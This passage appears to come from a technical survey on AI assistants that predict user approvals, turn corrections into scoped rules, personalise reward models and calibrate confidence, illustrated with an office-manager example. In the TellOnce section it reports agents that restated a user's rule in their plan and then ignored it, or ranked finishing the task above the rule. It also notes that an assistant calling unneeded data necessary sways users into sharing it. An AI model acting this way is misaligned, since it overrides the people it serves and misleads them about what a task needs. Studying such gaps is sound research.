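The combined version added suggestions from collaborative filtering to the language model's prompt, written like further examples. A suggestion might name a tax tool that requests a social security number and give the decision "Deny". The combined version included only the highest-confidence suggestions, which covered 35% of requests, because adding the rest lowered accuracy.

| Result | Collaborative filtering | Language model | Combined |
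|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all requests | 83.3% | 84.4% | 85.1% |
| Refusals predicted as approvals | 16.7% | 17.9% | 15.2% |
| Accuracy on confident predictions | 95.8% | 89.9% | 94.4% |
| Coverage of confident predictions | 27.3% | 18.8% | 25.9% |

The combined predictor was 85.1% accurate, with roughly 350 false approvals and 780 false refusals. It beat the language model alone by only 0.7 percentage points, about as much as the results varied between rounds of testing. On confident predictions, collaborative filtering alone was more accurate than the combination and covered slightly more requests. The better reason to add a language model is that it can judge new types of data.

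The predictor's 94.4% accuracy applies only to the 25.9% of requests it decides, about one in four, and the user answers the rest. It would have been about 82% accurate on those. A builder could accept lower accuracy to ask her fewer questions, but where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each error does.

### How much the history helped

The headline accuracy should be compared with a simple baseline, which the study's summary doesn't give. Participants allowed sharing in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions, so always predicting "allow" would have been right 69.3% of the time. The combined predictor easily beats that when it has a full history. When it had only demographics and stated attitudes, it scored 66.9%, which is worse than always predicting "allow".

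Even so, the version without history was better at spotting refusals than the always-allow rule, which would have missed all of them. It wrongly predicted approval for 30.6% of refusals. Its overall score was lower because it also predicted refusal for about a third of the requests that people allowed.

A history of one to four queries raised accuracy by 10.8 points, to 77.7%. A query could involve several pieces of data, so this history often included more than four decisions. Most of the improvement came from fewer false refusals, which fell by about 700. False approvals fell by only about 120, leaving 25.4% of refusals predicted as approvals. That share was 15.2% with the full history of four to 16 queries. A short history therefore mainly helped the predictor recognize what people would approve, and it needed a longer one to catch more of their refusals.

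Some of this improvement may come from learning how often each person says yes. Almost half the participants allowed sharing at much the same rate in every area of life, and a few answers are enough to identify someone who nearly always agrees. A rule that repeated each person's most common answer might therefore have done well too. Wu and colleagues compare their three models only with one another, so their results don't show how close such a rule would have come to the models' accuracy.

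### Who was hard to predict

Accuracy varied widely between users, averaging 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth and 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth. The best-predicted users had somewhat longer histories, with an average of 11.7 queries compared with 9.4, and their answers tended to vary less from one area to another.

The predictor was 49% accurate for one user, who usually shared data for travel, health and smart-home tasks but refused for finance, shopping and social ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that it applied the approvals from the first group to the second, or the refusals from the second to the first, depending on which made up more of the history. The office manager could show a similar split if she approved nearly all supplies and refused nearly all software. A single figure for how permissive she is would then mislead the predictor about both.

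Suggestions from similar users made predictions worse for some people. The suggestions were right 99.5% of the time for the best-predicted group but 89.5% for the worst. The language model followed almost every correct suggestion and tended to follow the wrong ones too. A user with unusual preferences therefore gets worse suggestions from other people's records, and the model doesn't reliably use her own record to reject them.

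Approvals were also much harder to predict for some types of data than for others. Accuracy was 100% for fitness goals but 59.1% for payment details, where the predictor refused 87.5% of the requests that people had allowed. Wrongly refusing a request is safer than sharing a card number without permission, but an assistant that buys things will often need payment details.

### Over-sharing and the limits of the vignettes

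Participants often agreed to share more data than a task required. Only 3% never did, and 90% did for at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. The researchers deliberately included some unneeded data. When the assistant presented this data as necessary and participants believed it was, they shared it 78.2% of the time, compared with about 38% when they recognised that the task didn't need it.

Some of them may have been happy to share it anyway, since the researchers decided what each task needed. But others presumably said yes because they trusted the assistant's account, and would have refused if they had known better. The office assistant has the same influence over its own evidence, because it writes the requests that the manager answers.

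The vignette study also made prediction easier by testing only the roughly half of the data for which participants answered "always" or "never". It left out the cases where they wanted the assistant to ask next time, which are often the doubtful ones, so the predictor never had to recognise that a user would rather decide for herself. Participants risked nothing by sharing a passport number with an imaginary travel tool, and the study didn't follow them for long enough to see whether "always" still held a month later.

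Live use is a harder test. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes a browser agent that predicted when its user would want to step in and asked only at those moments. The researchers had collected data on 20 people's behaviour, and they invited the same people back to try the agent. Ratings averaged 36.8% higher than those the participants had given earlier to an agent without the predictions. The researchers call this result preliminary, and people may rate a newer tool higher in a second session for other reasons. The ratings also measure how much users liked the agent, not how often it failed to ask when it should have.

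### Personalised reward models

Language model researchers have built personalised reward models, which score responses for one user, usually based on her past choices between pairs of responses. Such a model converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that she prefers the first. To predict approvals, a builder would have to adapt the model, for instance by treating each purchase as a choice between buying and not buying.

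Much of the recent work builds on variational preference learning, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. They assumed that a hidden list of numbers captures each user's tastes. An encoder reads several of the user's labelled comparisons and estimates the list with a mean and a variance, which represents how uncertain the estimate is. The reward model then uses the list to score a response. Training requires several comparisons from each person, but the system can then estimate a new user's list from a few labelled comparisons without retraining.

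Another approach, reward factorisation, learns a small set of reward functions that all users share and combines them differently for each one:

reward for a user = w₁ × reward₁ + w₂ × reward₂ + …

One shared function might favour short replies and another warm ones. For a new user, the system only has to learn how much weight to give each function. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports that doing this with fewer than ten answers from a new user improved a standard measure of ranking by 10–15% over one model for everybody. Training a separate model for each user worked badly because each model could learn only from that user's answers.

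Comparisons of such methods give widely varying results. Wang and colleagues tested several of them on three sets of simulated users. The table gives the share of new comparisons each method predicted correctly with the smaller of the study's two language models. Guessing would score 50%. Meta reward modelling, from *One Adapts to Any* (2026), searches for starting weights that a few examples from a new user can quickly improve.

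| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everybody | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| History as examples in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| Variational preference learning | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
| Meta reward modelling | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

Wang and colleagues' method updates a small part of the model's weights from the user's choices. Each comparison shifts those weights towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one, so swapping the labels exactly reverses the shift. When they repeated the swap test, 78% of the initially correct predictions changed, compared with 14% when the history was in the prompt. They ran the competing methods themselves on very small models, and variational preference learning may do better with a larger one. Still, the best result on two of the three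 datasets was below 65%.

Simulated users may also be easier to tell apart than real ones. PersonalLLM builds its users from different mixtures of existing reward models. One set of experiments in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) used reward models as the users. A method that adapts to a reward model from 50 examples may work less well for a person who changes her mind.

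Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested how much personal weights improve predictions on two datasets of real people's choices between chatbot responses. They split each user's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal part, then measured accuracy with the personal part set to zero. On the dataset with more choices per person (a median of 225), removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For new users with only five examples, adding a personal part lowered accuracy by 1.2 points because it fitted noise. The shared part alone was about three points more accurate than the original reward model.

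The method could find personal preferences when they were strong enough. With invented users who often wanted opposite things, a personal model reached 91% accuracy and a shared one only 52%. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that the real users' differences were therefore either small or of a kind the method couldn't represent. Their result is hard to reconcile with the gains from reward factorisation, which its developers also reported on PRISM, the other of the two datasets. Nobody has yet explained the difference. Published figures in this field also need care. Eldagla and colleagues report, citing private correspondence with the developers of LoRe, that a bug had inflated the accuracy of that earlier method, which is based on the same idea.

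Permission decisions may well be more personal than a choice between two chatbot answers. A few queries' worth of history considerably improved Wu and colleagues' predictor, perhaps because people hold firmer views about who gets their passport number than about which of two paragraphs reads better. For the office manager's fifth subscription, the builder could start with the estimate from other users and track how well the predictor matches her answers with and without her own history. If her history doesn't improve the predictions after a few dozen decisions, the supposedly personalised predictor is relying mostly on other users' data.

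## Turning a correction into a rule with the right scope

Suppose the assistant drafts an email asking Priya, a colleague, for last month's receipts, and closes it with "Best regards". The office manager changes the closing to "Thanks" and sends the email. The assistant has to decide the correction's scope, which is the set of other emails it applies to.

At least four rules fit the edit. They give different closings for the next few mails:

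| Rule: use "Thanks" in | Next mail to Priya | Mail to another colleague | Mail to a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| This mail only | Best regards | Best regards | Best regards |
| All mail to Priya | Thanks | Best regards | Best regards |
| All mail to colleagues | Thanks | Thanks | Best regards |
| All mail | Thanks | Thanks | Thanks |

Other rules fit too. The mail asked Priya for something, so perhaps the manager writes "Thanks" whenever she asks for a favour, whoever the recipient is. A single edit isn't enough to tell which rule is right. Later mails can settle it, but only if she reads the closings and bothers to fix the wrong ones.

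If the assistant picks too narrow a rule, the manager has to change "Best regards" to "Thanks" again tomorrow. After a few weeks she may give up, and the assistant may then take the unedited "Best regards" as a sign that she likes it. If it picks too broad a rule, it writes "Thanks" under a letter refusing to pay a supplier's disputed invoice. She can fix that in a draft but not after the letter is sent, and if she never sees the mail, she may never correct the rule. The assistant can therefore reasonably apply a new rule more broadly in drafts she reviews than in mail it sends by itself.

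The scope of a correction also affects approval predictions. When the manager refused the standing desk and added "not before the new budget year", she could have meant desks, furniture or anything expensive. Each reading lowers the predicted chance of approval for a different set of purchases.

Some assistants turn a single answer into a general rule. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that invites speakers to a seminar series. In the paper's worked example, a professor asks to speak by video, which no existing rule covers, so the assistant asks the organiser. The organiser types "Zoom is allowed", and the assistant adds a rule allowing Zoom for any speaker who requests it. He may have meant to allow it for everyone who asks, or only for this professor. Because the rule is in plain language, he can read it and narrow it.

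Ten people tried this assistant over two days with simulated speakers. One reported that edits to greetings and closings carried over into later drafts. The average effort rating fell from 3.20 to 1.88 on a seven-point scale, although participants were also getting used to the tool.

### From a message to a rule

The manager could spare the assistant some guessing by writing, "Sign off with 'Thanks' to people in the office, except Martin." Turning even this sentence into a working rule takes several steps. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out these steps for coding agents. The system keeps its rules outside the agent's language model, so nobody has to retrain the model.

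The system first has to recognise that a message contains a correction. A language model reads the message without the rest of the conversation and flags it if it might contain a correction. For a flagged message, the system reads the recent conversation to find out what words like "that" refer to. It then lists what the user rejected and what she still accepts, with exact quotations from her message.

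Next, the agent decides whether the correction should last beyond the current task. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" rules out outside packages only while the agent reorganises this code. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for the whole project, even if the user says it only once.

If the correction should last, the system extracts the behaviour, the conditions and any exceptions. In the manager's sentence, the behaviour is closing with "Thanks", the condition is that the recipient works in the office, and the exception is Martin.

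The system then compares the result with the rules it already has. It can keep, revise, replace or split an existing rule, or add a new one, but it removes a requirement only if the user explicitly takes it back. If the manager later writes "Martin's fine too", the system should delete the exception rather than add a second rule about Martin.

If the behaviour or scope is still unclear, the system searches the conversation once more, and if that doesn't resolve it, creates no active rule. TellOnce requires the user's own words as support for every rule, so it could not create one if the manager changed "Best regards" to "Thanks" without comment. The office assistant would have to ask her what she meant or infer a rule from the edit by another method.

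Finally, the system tries to prepare a check that it can run on later work. A simple program can enforce a word limit, but a rule about colleagues needs a language model to judge whether it applies. Before using a check, the system generates three to nine test cases, including work that follows the rule, work that breaks it and work the rule doesn't cover. A separate model call labels the cases without seeing the expected answers. The system activates the check only if all the labels match those answers and the check gives the right result on every case. A clear rule without a reliable check stays in the agent's instructions as advice.

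Zhou and colleagues tested these steps separately. Of 192 instructions, 48 applied only to the current task, and the system correctly stored none of them. It also held back on all 24 that didn't make clear when the rule should apply. It accepted 113 of the 120 that were meant to last, and two language model judges agreed that it had captured the full meaning of 105. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, it held back on only 18 of the 24 unclear instructions, so how often the system guesses at a scope depends on the model.

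In a set of 31 clearly stated rules, the system could not have checked compliance with 19 from what it could observe, and it correctly declined to write checks for them. It produced fully validated checks for eight of the other 12.

### Remembering a correction and obeying it

An agent can store a correction, find it again at the right moment and still ignore it. Zhou and colleagues call this the access–compliance gap. They measured it using 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents over about two months, in which they found 142 cases where the agent's behaviour conflicted with one of the user's corrections. They turned 19 of the cases into test tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had deleted its temporary files before stopping. The task descriptions didn't mention the preferences being checked.

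Without any rules, six language models met an average of 31.6% of the checks, presumably because an agent might satisfy some of the preferences anyway. With Mem0, a memory store that retrieved up to five notes about past corrections, they met 42.5%. They met 55.0% with all 29 written rules in the prompt and 54.0% with only the relevant ones. Adding explicit conditions and a checker to the relevant rules raised the figure to 70.1%.

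Mem0's result may partly reflect a failure to retrieve the right notes. Retrieval can't explain the 55.0% result, because the model was given every rule and still failed 45% of the checks. In some of these failures, the agent repeated the rule in its plan and then didn't follow it. In others, it treated the rule as less important than finishing the task.

The percentages may not apply to other people. They come from one user, and the researchers chose preferences that had caused repeated friction, which are probably the hardest for agents to follow. With 29 checks, each check accounts for 3.4 percentage points of a single model's score, so the difference between 55.0% and 54.0% means little.

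The larger experiment tested whether agents could learn from corrections and apply them to new tasks. Zhou and colleagues created three simulated users, each with a hidden profile of preferences, conditions and exceptions. While an agent worked through a set of learning tasks, the simulated user could correct it at most once per question. The researchers then froze the agent's stored rules and gave it new tasks with no further corrections. The tasks were long, multi-step work scenarios from ClawArena and travel-planning tasks from MemoryArena, both existing collections.

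The table shows the share of questions on which the agent clearly went against at least one of the user's preferences. PGMem, a memory system that organises its notes as a graph, was the strongest competitor. GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol are OpenAI models.

| Tasks and model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 83.1% | 73.6% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 93.0% | 81.5% | 39.2% |
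| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 96.1% | 88.1% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 53.6% | 36.5% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 47.5% | 15.6% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 33.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% |

TellOnce had the fewest violations in every row, and the agents did their tasks about as well as before. Checking explains only part of the improvement, because writing clear rules also helped. On ClawArena with GPT-5.6 Luna, putting all of TellOnce's rules in the prompt as text gave a violation rate of 54.6%, compared with 73.6% for PGMem. Selecting the relevant rules made little difference, lowering the rate to 49.8%. Checking and repairing the work then lowered it to 34.7%.

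A single language model, GPT-6 Luna, simulated the users, wrote TellOnce's rules and checks, and scored the final results. It scored the work without information about which system had produced it, but its scores may still match its own interpretation of a preference more often than a person's would. Zhou and colleagues compared their simulation method with real corrections from five AI researchers. The method was good at predicting when a researcher would object, but it identified the preference behind the objection only 66.8% of the time. TellOnce also made extra model calls, and Zhou and colleagues did not give the other systems the same amount of computation.

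If the office assistant signs a letter to a hostile supplier with "Thanks," its predictor may correctly give the letter a low chance of the manager's approval. Because of the gap, that prediction helps only if the assistant runs the predictor on the finished letter and acts on the result.

### Keeping rules as text or changing the model

A builder can store what the assistant has learned as text, as TellOnce does, or change the language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential text-based method. Its general framework, PRELUDE, treats each edit as evidence of a hidden preference that the assistant can describe in words, and its algorithm, CIPHER, implements that framework.

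After a substantial edit, CIPHER uses a language model to describe the preference that best explains it, such as "informal, short, no closing". It stores the description with a numerical summary of the text the user was working from. For a new task, it finds the most similar earlier texts, combines their descriptions into one and adds that to the prompt. The researchers tested it over 200 rounds each of summarising and email writing. GPT-4 simulated a user whose preferences depended on the kind of document, such as no closing in emails to friends but a professional closing in reports to superiors. On both tasks, CIPHER's drafts needed less editing in total than those from the other methods tested.

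CIPHER applies a preference wherever the new text resembles the old one, without an explicit scope. This works if similar texts call for similar treatment. But a mail to Priya about a late invoice may resemble one to the supplier about the same invoice, though the manager would close them differently. CIPHER also treats a draft as satisfactory if the edit is smaller than a set threshold. Changing "Best regards" to "Thanks" alters only a couple of words, so with a high threshold CIPHER would miss the correction.

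Gao and colleagues point out that the user can read and correct a text description, and that the developer doesn't have to train a model for each person, which would be expensive and might undo the results of earlier safety tests. The main disadvantage of text is that the model may not follow it.

Model editing changes a small, chosen part of a model's weights so that the model answers certain questions differently, without relying on the prompt. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) applied the technique to user preferences. When unrelated chat came before the test question, edited models continued to reflect the user's preference through ten turns. When the preference was only in the prompt, fewer than 20% of responses reflected it by the eighth turn. Editing hardly changed scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests.

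Someone still has to choose the scope of an edit to the weights, which is the set of questions whose answers should change while all others stay the same. ROME, one of the editing methods tested, worked well on the original wording but failed to generalise to rephrased or indirect questions, so the resulting rule was in effect too narrow. Huang and colleagues improved generalisation by editing with several synonyms for each preference, and most of the benefit came from the first three.

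Their evidence has limits for an office assistant. They tested small open models on preferences from synthetic profiles, such as a favourite food, which have no conditions or exceptions. They did not compare editing with retrieving the preference again when it becomes relevant, although they argue that retrieval has the same problem as prompting. Edited weights would also be harder for the manager to inspect than a list of rules.

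Fine-tuning changes the weights by training on many examples. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, analysed three ways of using an edit for this. The model can learn to imitate the edited version, to prefer the edited version over the draft, or to produce drafts that need less editing. Imitation works best when users fix everything. Under the paper's assumptions, the drafts and the user's ideal versions are related by:

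gap after editing ≤ (1 − γ) × gap before editing

Here γ is the lowest probability that the user's edit turns a draft into her ideal version. If γ is 0.3, up to 70% of the gap between the drafts and her ideal versions may remain after she edits. A model trained to imitate the edited versions can learn the flaws she left unfixed, and collecting more of the same data doesn't remove this error. Training the model to learn that the edited version is better than the draft avoids the problem, because it doesn't assume that the edited version is ideal. However, this requires past drafts varied enough to show how different kinds of response compare.

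Misra and colleagues tested the theory with simulated users. Some fixed everything they disliked, while others fixed only a random selection of faults each time. Without training, the model's summaries needed edits equal to about 95% of their length. Training it to imitate the thorough users' edits lowered this to 54%, but imitating the partial edits lowered it only to 93%, with large differences between runs. Learning from comparisons gave 83% with users who made partial edits, but 108% with thorough users, which was worse than no training. For emails, learning from comparisons worked better than imitation with both types of user. The researchers got more dependable results by training several models and switching to the one whose output needed the least editing.

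The fine-tuning used 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails. An office manager will not produce that many edits, so fine-tuning suits a company that pools edits from many users better than an assistant learning one person's closings. Text rules are probably better for her, provided something checks whether the assistant follows them.

### What an edit leaves uncorrected

Correcting only some faults can slow down learning even if every correction is right. *Learning from partial correction* (Dasgupta and Luby, 2017) studies a learner that shows an expert several predictions at once. The expert accepts the whole set if it is correct and otherwise fixes one wrong part.

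In an office version of their simplest example, suppose the manager wants a short justification on every order, but the assistant has been leaving it out. The assistant assumes that she wants justifications only above some price, so it only has to learn that price. Every week it shows her the same ten orders, priced from $100 to $1,000 in steps of $100. She adds a justification to the most expensive order that lacks one, because that omission bothers her most, and ignores the rest. After the first week, the assistant learns to justify orders of $1,000. After the second, it lowers the limit to $900. After five weeks, it still leaves out half of the justifications.

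If she had corrected orders at random, one or two corrections would usually have achieved as much. From a correction to the $400 order, the assistant can also learn how to handle every order above $400. If she had started with the cheapest order, a single correction would have settled all ten.

With c items in the set, an expert who corrects the most glaring flaw each round needs c/2 rounds to halve the error, while random corrections take a number of rounds that doesn't grow with c. Dasgupta and Luby call the expert's behaviour "hardly pathological". The slow progress also depends on the assistant choosing the narrowest rule that fits the corrections so far. An assistant that generalised more broadly would learn faster here but would more often apply a rule where it doesn't belong.

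Dasgupta and Luby also proved a limit on how bad this can get. Whichever fault the expert chooses to fix, the number of rounds needed is at most on the order of:

(c / ε) × log(|H| / δ)

Here ε is the share of sets that may still contain an error, |H| is the number of rules the learner considers, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The number of rounds can grow in proportion to c, and in at least one example it must. An assistant that shows the manager fewer uncertain details at a time may therefore need fewer rounds of feedback, though she must look at more requests to cover everything.

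The guarantee assumes that the expert never accepts a set containing an error and that one of the candidate rules is right. But an office manager will sometimes miss an error. She may also choose her closings for a reason the assistant has no record of, and then no rule about recipients will fit her edits.

Even when a perfectly attentive expert corrects one part, the assistant can't infer whether the other parts are right. The expert confirms every part only by accepting the whole set. So if the assistant needs to know about the payment term that the manager left alone in the supplier email, it has to ask her.

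### Rules that conflict, expire or go stale

Suppose the assistant has learned to keep its replies short. If the manager writes "be detailed this time", the assistant should make an exception and keep the rule, but if she writes "from now on, be more detailed", it should replace the rule. TellOnce makes this distinction and gives the user's current instructions priority over anything it has stored.

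Two current rules can also conflict. The manager may want "Thanks" in mail to colleagues and "Yours sincerely" in formal letters, and then ask for a formal letter to a colleague about a contract. Neither rule is an exception to the other, so the assistant has to ask which one applies and save the answer as an exception to the rule that doesn't.

Zhou and colleagues tested TellOnce's rule updates on 16 real corrections. The system chose the right kind of update in 15 cases, but identified the right rule to change in only 13 of those. Most mistakes occurred when several stored rules covered similar things. Finding the rules that apply to an everyday task also gets harder as the collection grows. With 47 rules stored, the system found 93.3% of the rules that applied to a task, and 84.8% of those it selected were relevant. With 497 rules, these figures fell to 80.0% and 70.2%. Deleting outdated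 rules therefore helps the assistant find the relevant ones.

Several recent benchmarks test how assistants handle a user's change of mind. In *AlpsBench* (2026), the assistant reads new dialogue and must decide whether to keep a stored preference, modify it or add another. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) includes a test of whether an assistant follows a newer preference when an outdated one is still in memory. *EvoArena* (2026) includes conversation histories in which a preference changes between one and five times.

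Leaving a withdrawn preference in the prompt can cause errors even if the text clearly marks it as withdrawn. In one test in *When Context Changes* (2026), a user updated a preference and mentioned the old one, explaining that it was no longer current. When the researchers moved this mention closer to the final question without changing the wording, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave the old preference in 36.7% of its answers, up from 14.8%. GPT-4o, a larger model, never gave it in either version. An assistant built on a small model should probably keep withdrawn rules in a log for the user and out of the prompt.

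Users often change their habits without saying so. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) describes detecting this by comparing a user's recent behaviour with a long-term average that gives more weight to newer behaviour. If the manager has used "Thanks" in about 40% of her mail over the past year but in nine of the last ten messages, her preference may have changed. But she may just have asked for a lot of favours that week, so the assistant shouldn't rewrite the rule on this evidence alone.

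Knowing whether a preference still holds is even harder when the assistant hears about an event that may have changed it but hasn't yet seen the user act differently. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests this with six-month conversation histories of 360 simulated users. In one example, a user who liked Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct frameworks, but she doesn't say so. The assistant must then choose the response that suits her from five options, one of which usually reflects the old preference.

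All 25 models chose the outdated option more often than if they had spread their errors evenly. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the full set of questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. Newer models may do better. The researchers also made the test harder by keeping only the questions that five models got wrong without the conversation history.

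Two of the newest models did no better when the researchers gave them only the relevant conversations, but adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points. Li and colleagues conclude that models remember what users said but fail to update their beliefs about what users want. But some of these updates may be unreasonable to expect. Plenty of chief executives enjoy Socratic discussion, so even a careful human reader might not guess the new preference from a promotion.

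The researchers also measured how often events change real people's preferences. Over 13 weeks, 160 participants rated six preferences that they thought a planned experience might affect, once before it and again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings, between two and five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. So large changes were fairly common, but most events didn't cause one. If the manager mentions that Priya has become her boss, the assistant should keep the rule about "Thanks", but the next time it writes to Priya, it can ask the manager whether the rule still applies.

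Some rules need an end date from the start. The manager's "not before the new budget year" should lower the predicted approval for a standing desk only until that year begins. She didn't promise to approve the desk then, so the assistant should return to its earlier estimate of 55% and ask her again.

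## Checking and repairing the predictor's confidence

When the new budget year begins, the assistant again gives the standing desk a 55% chance of approval. The manager's answer won't show whether that figure was right, because either answer is likely at 55%. To check the predictor's confidence, its builder has to compare many predictions with her answers.

Suppose the assistant makes predictions for 100 new purchases and then asks her about every one, including those it would normally have bought without asking. She approves 85.

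| Predicted chance of approval | Purchases | Approved | Share approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 10 points |
| 70% | 20 | 15 | 75% | 5 points |
| 90% | 20 | 18 | 90% | 0 points |
| 98% | 50 | 47 | 94% | 4 points |

### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram plots each group as a point, with the predicted chance along the bottom and the share she approved up the side. The points of a perfectly calibrated predictor lie on the diagonal. Here the 40% and 70% points lie above the diagonal, but the 98% point lies below it, so the predictor looks overconfident about the purchases the assistant would make on its own.

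The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = sum over groups of (purchases in group / all purchases) × |share approved − predicted chance|

For the table, this is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.04, or four percentage points.

The Brier score and the log score don't need groups. Let p be the predicted chance of approval and y her answer, which is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. Then:

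Brier score = average of (p − y)²

log score = average of −ln(probability given to her actual answer)

The predictor in the table has a Brier score of 0.111 and a log score of 0.377, where lower is better for both. The yes-to-everything predictor from earlier, which gives every purchase an 85% chance of approval, would have an ECE of zero on the same purchases, but its Brier and log scores would be worse, at 0.128 and 0.423.

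Both scores also reward honest probabilities. If the manager will approve a purchase with probability q and the predictor reports p, the expected Brier score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the predictor does best by reporting exactly q. The expected log score is also lowest at p = q. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Some reasonable-looking scores lack it, such as the distance between p and y. When q is 0.8, the expected distance is 0.32 for a prediction of 80% but only 0.20 for a prediction of 100%.

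The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If the predictor had given the three refused purchases in the bottom row a 99.9% chance of approval instead of 98%, the Brier penalty for each would have risen only from 0.96 to almost 1, but the log penalty would have risen from 3.9 to 6.9. At 100% the log penalty is infinite, so builders usually cap predictions just short of certainty.

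### A calibrated predictor that never finds a refusal

For a user who approves 97% of actions, a constant prediction of 97% is perfectly calibrated but never identifies an action the user would refuse. Its Brier score is 0.029, much better than the 0.111 above. The builder should therefore compare the predictor's Brier score with that of a constant prediction for the same user.

Averaging over different kinds of action can hide a similar failure. Suppose the predictor gives a 90% chance of approval to each of 80 supply orders and 20 software subscriptions, and the manager approves 78 of the supply orders and 12 of the subscriptions. She approved 90 out of 100, so the predictor looks calibrated. But she approved only 60% of the subscriptions, so the predictor is 30 points overconfident about software, which accounts for eight of its ten wrong predictions.

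*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows how uneven a reward model's performance can be. The researchers trained reward models on about 186,000 pieces of user feedback from chatbot conversations. Some users had complained when the chatbot correctly refused a sensitive request, and the researchers fixed about 572 of the misleading labels these complaints produced. Without this correction, the smaller of their two models was about as accurate on ordinary chat (80.0% instead of 79.3%), but its accuracy on requests that a chatbot should refuse fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

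The builder should also report false approvals separately, both as a share of the purchases the assistant makes alone and as a share of the purchases the manager would refuse. If the assistant acts alone whenever the prediction is at least 90%, it makes 70 of the purchases in the table, and the manager would have refused five of them. She would therefore have to send back about 7% of the purchases it makes alone. But she refused only 15 purchases in total, so the assistant lets through a third of what she would have refused.

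### How little fifty answers prove

In the bottom row, the predictor claimed 98% and was right 47 times out of 50. A predictor whose 98% was exactly right would do that badly or worse about 8% of the time:

1 − (0.98⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴⁹ + 1,225 × 0.02² × 0.98⁴⁸) ≈ 0.08

So the builder can't conclude that the predictor is overconfident, but can't rule it out either. A standard 95% interval for the true approval rate runs from about 84% to 99%. If the predictor kept the same success rate over 200 purchases, it would have 12 failures instead of the expected four, and that many would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

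Small samples also inflate the ECE. Random variation creates gaps in every group, and they can't cancel out because the formula ignores their direction. A perfectly calibrated predictor that made the same 100 predictions would have an average ECE of about 4.6 points, which is more than the four points in the table. Even large tests leave some uncertainty. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested a language model on 1,000 exam questions, and the 95% interval for its ECE ran from 7.5 to 12.6 points.

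Testing each kind of action separately makes the samples even smaller. A perfectly calibrated predictor that made 50 predictions at 98% for each of five kinds of purchase would have a one-in-three chance of looking as bad as the bottom row on at least one kind. The builder can reduce these false alarms by combining the manager's results for each kind with those of other users, as in the earlier formula for estimating approval rates, but only if the predictor makes similar mistakes for those users.

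### Doubt about one user and disagreement among many

When the predictor gives a 50% chance that the manager will approve a software subscription, that can mean two things. She may approve about half of such requests based on factors missing from her record, so one more answer won't help much. Or she may nearly always give the same answer, but the predictor doesn't have enough data to tell which, and asking her once could almost settle it.

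To separate these cases, a builder can keep several models that all fit her record and calculate how much her answer would reveal about which one is right:

information from asking = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer. It is one bit at 50% and zero when the answer is certain. If one model predicts 90% and another 10%, their average is 50% and her answer would provide 0.53 bits of information about which model is right. If both predict 50%, it would provide none. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses this information gain to choose which questions to ask a person.

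Disagreement among users is different from both. If 60% of users always approve subscriptions and 40% always refuse them, a 60% chance of approval is a well-calibrated prediction for a user the assistant has never met. After she has given a few answers, the predictor can give a probability near 0% or 100% for her, even though users disagree as much as before.

A language model can learn to predict this disagreement. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained two small models to compare two chatbot responses and state the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the second. They tried two training methods, each with 50,000 labels. For supervised fine-tuning, they collected ten labels for each of 5,000 prompts and trained the model to give the share of labels that favoured the second response. For reinforcement learning, they collected one label for each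 of 50,000 prompts and rewarded the model using the Brier or log score of its stated probability. One label per prompt is enough because both scores are proper. If 70% of people prefer the second response, the model gets the highest average reward by stating 70%, even though each label is only a yes or a no.

The table gives agreement with the majority on 1,000 test prompts, and the ECE. Temperature scaling, described below, adjusts a model's probabilities without retraining it.

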